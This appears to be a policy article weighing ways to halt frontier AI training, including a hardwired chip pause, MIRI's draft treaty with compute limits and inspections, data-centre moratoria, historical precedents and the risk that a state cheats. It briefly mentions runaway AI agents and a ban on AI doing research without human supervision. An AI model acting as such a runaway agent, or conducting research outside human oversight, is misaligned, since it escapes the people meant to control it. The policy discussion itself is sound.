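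Fithian and Holliday respond to the concern about cheating mainly by pointing to the scale it would require. They say that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that a country that wanted to go far beyond it would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The country would have to pretend the whole time that the chips were doing something else. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of the Mona Lisa.

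### A treaty with inspectors

MIRI's design, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 with a full draft treaty, would have countries prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and is below the compute used to train some models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues set it this low because they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low, and because developers get more out of the same compute every year.

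To enforce the limits, countries would find their existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside them, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training on a cluster of that size would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days and the prohibited level in about five years. The cluster would be enough for a university group but of little use for frontier training, at least with today's methods.

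The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Because the two countries don't trust each other, each could also verify compliance independently. They would look for chips through sales records, mandatory reports, spies, whistleblowers, electricity use and inspections on demand. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might replace some of the visits by reporting how the chips were being used.

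The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. A country that stayed out would face export controls on chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would respond to a violator with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and then with whatever other means it had to disrupt the violator's project.

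| | Hardwired pause | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What countries prohibit | Making training chips and training frontier models | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence |
| Installed chips | Registration and monitoring, then replacement | Monitored facilities, where they can stay in use |
| What inspectors check | Chip factories, the register and the use of old chips | Chip factories, data centres, permitted training runs and researchers' work |
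| Who checks | The US and China check each other; a few governments control the suppliers | The US and China separately, and a joint technical body |
| Length | About ten years | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a third proposal, in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to each frontier developer and permission to read its messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could enforce narrow rules that cannot be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI do research without people. But inspectors from a rival country would learn how the company builds its models, and they would miss any undeclared laboratory.

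### How long could it hold?

Better algorithms are the greatest threat to a long stop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen by two-thirds each year. Suppose a country wants to train a model as capable as one made with 2026 methods and ten times Astra's compute. With those methods, it would need about a million chips for five months. The table shows how many chips it would need later in a stop.

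| Years into the stop | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency grows by half every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 111,000 | 444,000 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 132,000 |
| 10 | 17 | 17,000 |

If efficiency kept tripling, Fithian's thieves would need only a small bag by the tenth year. The slower rate in the right-hand column is also an assumption. Progress would probably slow during a stop, because researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, but a few thousand chips would still be enough for many experiments, which existing AI models could help design.

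Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the length of their pause depends on these gains. MIRI's answer is to restrict research, which is the most unusual part of its treaty and probably the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect an idea for a better algorithm sent by email. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven in one step, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After another such step, a hidden cluster that inspectors had considered too small to matter would become dangerous.

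A stop on training also gets harder to protect against cheating if hardware keeps accumulating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke an agreement on the first day. The extra time is needed because the country has been getting about four fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and it learns less as the gap closes. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months to catch up. The countries would then have to monitor each other more intensively because they would have less time to react.

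In the paper's example, the agreement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for both countries for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unattractive from the start. Joint commitments to safety research, which make the pause more valuable, extend the original 19 months to about 25. These durations are illustrative, but all are far shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and the plan would let frontier development resume in 2040.

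In this model, the follower catches up faster because its supply of chips grows each year. A hardwired pause would end that growth by stopping the chip factories, so it might last much longer than the example suggests. But better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips, and stopping the factories wouldn't prevent them.

Governments also have to decide how capable AI may become before they halt training. *AI breakout time* argues that the later they halt it, the less time a violator needs to reach dangerous capabilities, because each new model speeds up work on its successor. An early halt therefore gives inspectors more time to react. It is also harder to win support for, since fewer people will have seen AI do anything that frightens them.

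### Banning data centres

A moratorium on new data centres is a cruder way to slow training. It needs no treaty or AI experts, because a town council can refuse a building permit and anybody can see whether construction has started. Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. Many local opponents of data centres care more about electricity bills, water and noise than about superintelligence, so a moratorium can attract supporters who would never campaign for an AI treaty.

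But it does little to control what happens inside existing data centres. A developer that uses half of its compute for research could double its training by turning customers away. It could also replace old chips with better ones in the same building. A hospital or bank that only wants to run existing models would find it harder to get computing power, which is the opposite of what the hardwired pause is meant to do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list broad bans on data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash could bring.

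Companies can also build in other countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and power they used, and began approving a limited number again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. An American moratorium could likewise move construction to the Gulf or to other countries with cheap power, where American inspectors would have less authority.

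### What happened in earlier moratoria

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared the work might create dangerous microbes. Researchers complied, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines the following year and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. Within a decade, patients were using insulin that bacteria had made with a human gene.

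This moratorium lasted about seven months. It ended well because scientists could agree on practical precautions, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, and because few of them lost money by waiting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may manage to. There is also no agreed equivalent yet of the secure laboratory for an AI far more capable than people.

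The American government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more deadly. The decision followed several accidents at federal laboratories. The government exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The pause did not bind private or foreign laboratories. The dispute over the research continued, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A pause that relied on withholding government funding would restrain frontier AI even less, since companies pay for almost all of it.

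The closest precedent for a stop between rival powers is less encouraging. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they had no agreed system of inspection. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. It had prepared its tests before announcing them, and within two months it exploded the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the three countries reached a lasting agreement by limiting it to what each could verify by itself. They banned every kind of test except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

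### If a rival cheats

In its June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic discussed a coordinated pause and conceded that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company added that the incentive to cheat is enormous, because whoever continues in secret could take the lead. The National University of Singapore published a commentary that quotes the missile silo comparison as a reason why a pause would fail.

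Fithian says that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If he is right, China would struggle to hide a project large enough to pass the American frontier in the first years of a pause. The United States has more chips and could hide a project more easily, so Beijing has at least as much reason to insist on inspections as Washington does. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that both governments would also have to think about later rounds, because a country that cheated might gain for a while and then lose much more when the other resumed the race. As in Scholz's enforcement game, the prospect of that loss deters only a government that cares enough about later rounds, and one that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might not.

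None of this helps if either the United States or China refuses to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could no longer follow American ones. Scher and colleagues think a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Fithian thinks the suppliers' governments could greatly slow a superpower that kept building openly, but that forcing one to pause would be much harder than persuading it to.

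### Who controls the enforcers?

Nora Belrose fears that the institutions needed for a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. MIRI's draft gives some grounds for this fear, because it would let governments track chips and monitor researchers, and would give two countries most of the power to decide what everyone else may train. The hardwired pause raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Whoever approves the models that go into the chips decides which models the world uses, and the developers of those models could become what Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday call "privileged monopolists".

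Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They say that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict some nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and requiring several countries to agree.

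Their reply is persuasive about the danger of leaving superintelligence to a company, but regulating the industry would also avoid that outcome, with less surveillance. The safeguards are also weakest against China and the United States, where the treaty most needs them. If either country broke the agreement, the other members could hardly overrule it, and a coalition that went beyond sanctions to disrupt a nuclear power's data centres would risk a war. Inspections that caught a violation while it was still small would reduce that risk.

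### A stop that never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett gave a personal estimate in 2023 that the chance of a long legal stop is between 10% and 50%. He means restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market.

California's experience with nuclear power shows how a conditional ban can last for decades. In 1976 the state prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Many people must have expected this to take a few years, but the federal government has still not opened a permanent site, and the law remained in force in 2025. People who wanted the waste problem solved therefore got the same result as people who simply opposed nuclear power.

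The conditions for ending an AI stop are vaguer than California's. The superintelligence statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a "broad scientific consensus" or how to measure "public buy-in". The NUS commentary makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's report, which recognises that a credible pause needs conditions for starting and ending and someone to judge them, but does not supply any. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions: a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Someone would still have to judge whether each condition had been met, and Scher and colleagues leave open whether governments should also have to solve problems such as mass unemployment first.

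A fixed term would be a more reliable protection than a list of conditions. If the stop expired after ten years unless both countries voted to renew it, those who wanted to extend it would have to make their case again. But governments might then have to choose between renewing a stop they no longer wanted and lifting it before AI was safe. MIRI prefers an agreement that can last for decades, arguing that leaders could always shorten it, but Barnett worries that they would not.

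The hardwired pause would be slow to reverse even after everybody agreed to end it, because factories would have to switch production back and developers would have to replace chips that could not train. This would delay the benefits of safe AI, but it would also soften the sudden jump that an overhang could cause and make open defection slower.

### Washington, Beijing and the G20

In September, before the hardwired pause was public, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement that both countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. A complete stop would require more than any of these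 agreements.

The United States and China have not got as far as the first item. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. An incident channel might keep either country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but it doesn't limit training or let anyone inspect a data centre.

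The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. This would not commit either government to stopping training. Both could begin the work while they still disagree, since the tools for checking whether a registered chip is training need years more development. MIRI proposes to begin similarly, with transparency and confidence-building, because it accepts that there is not yet the political will for its treaty.

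Mutual suspicion extends beyond the two governments. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it published its June report. A reader in Shanghai can easily conclude that the company wants to halt development while it is ahead. Washington might dispel some of that suspicion by offering to open American data centres to inspection first.

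Britain has proposed an AI compact in the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. The group includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it brings together the two leading AI powers and most of the governments that could cut off the supply of chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, is not a member. The G20 has no permanent staff and relies on its members to carry out what they agree. It could endorse common tests or a system for reporting incidents, but it has no inspectorate, which a stop on training would need.
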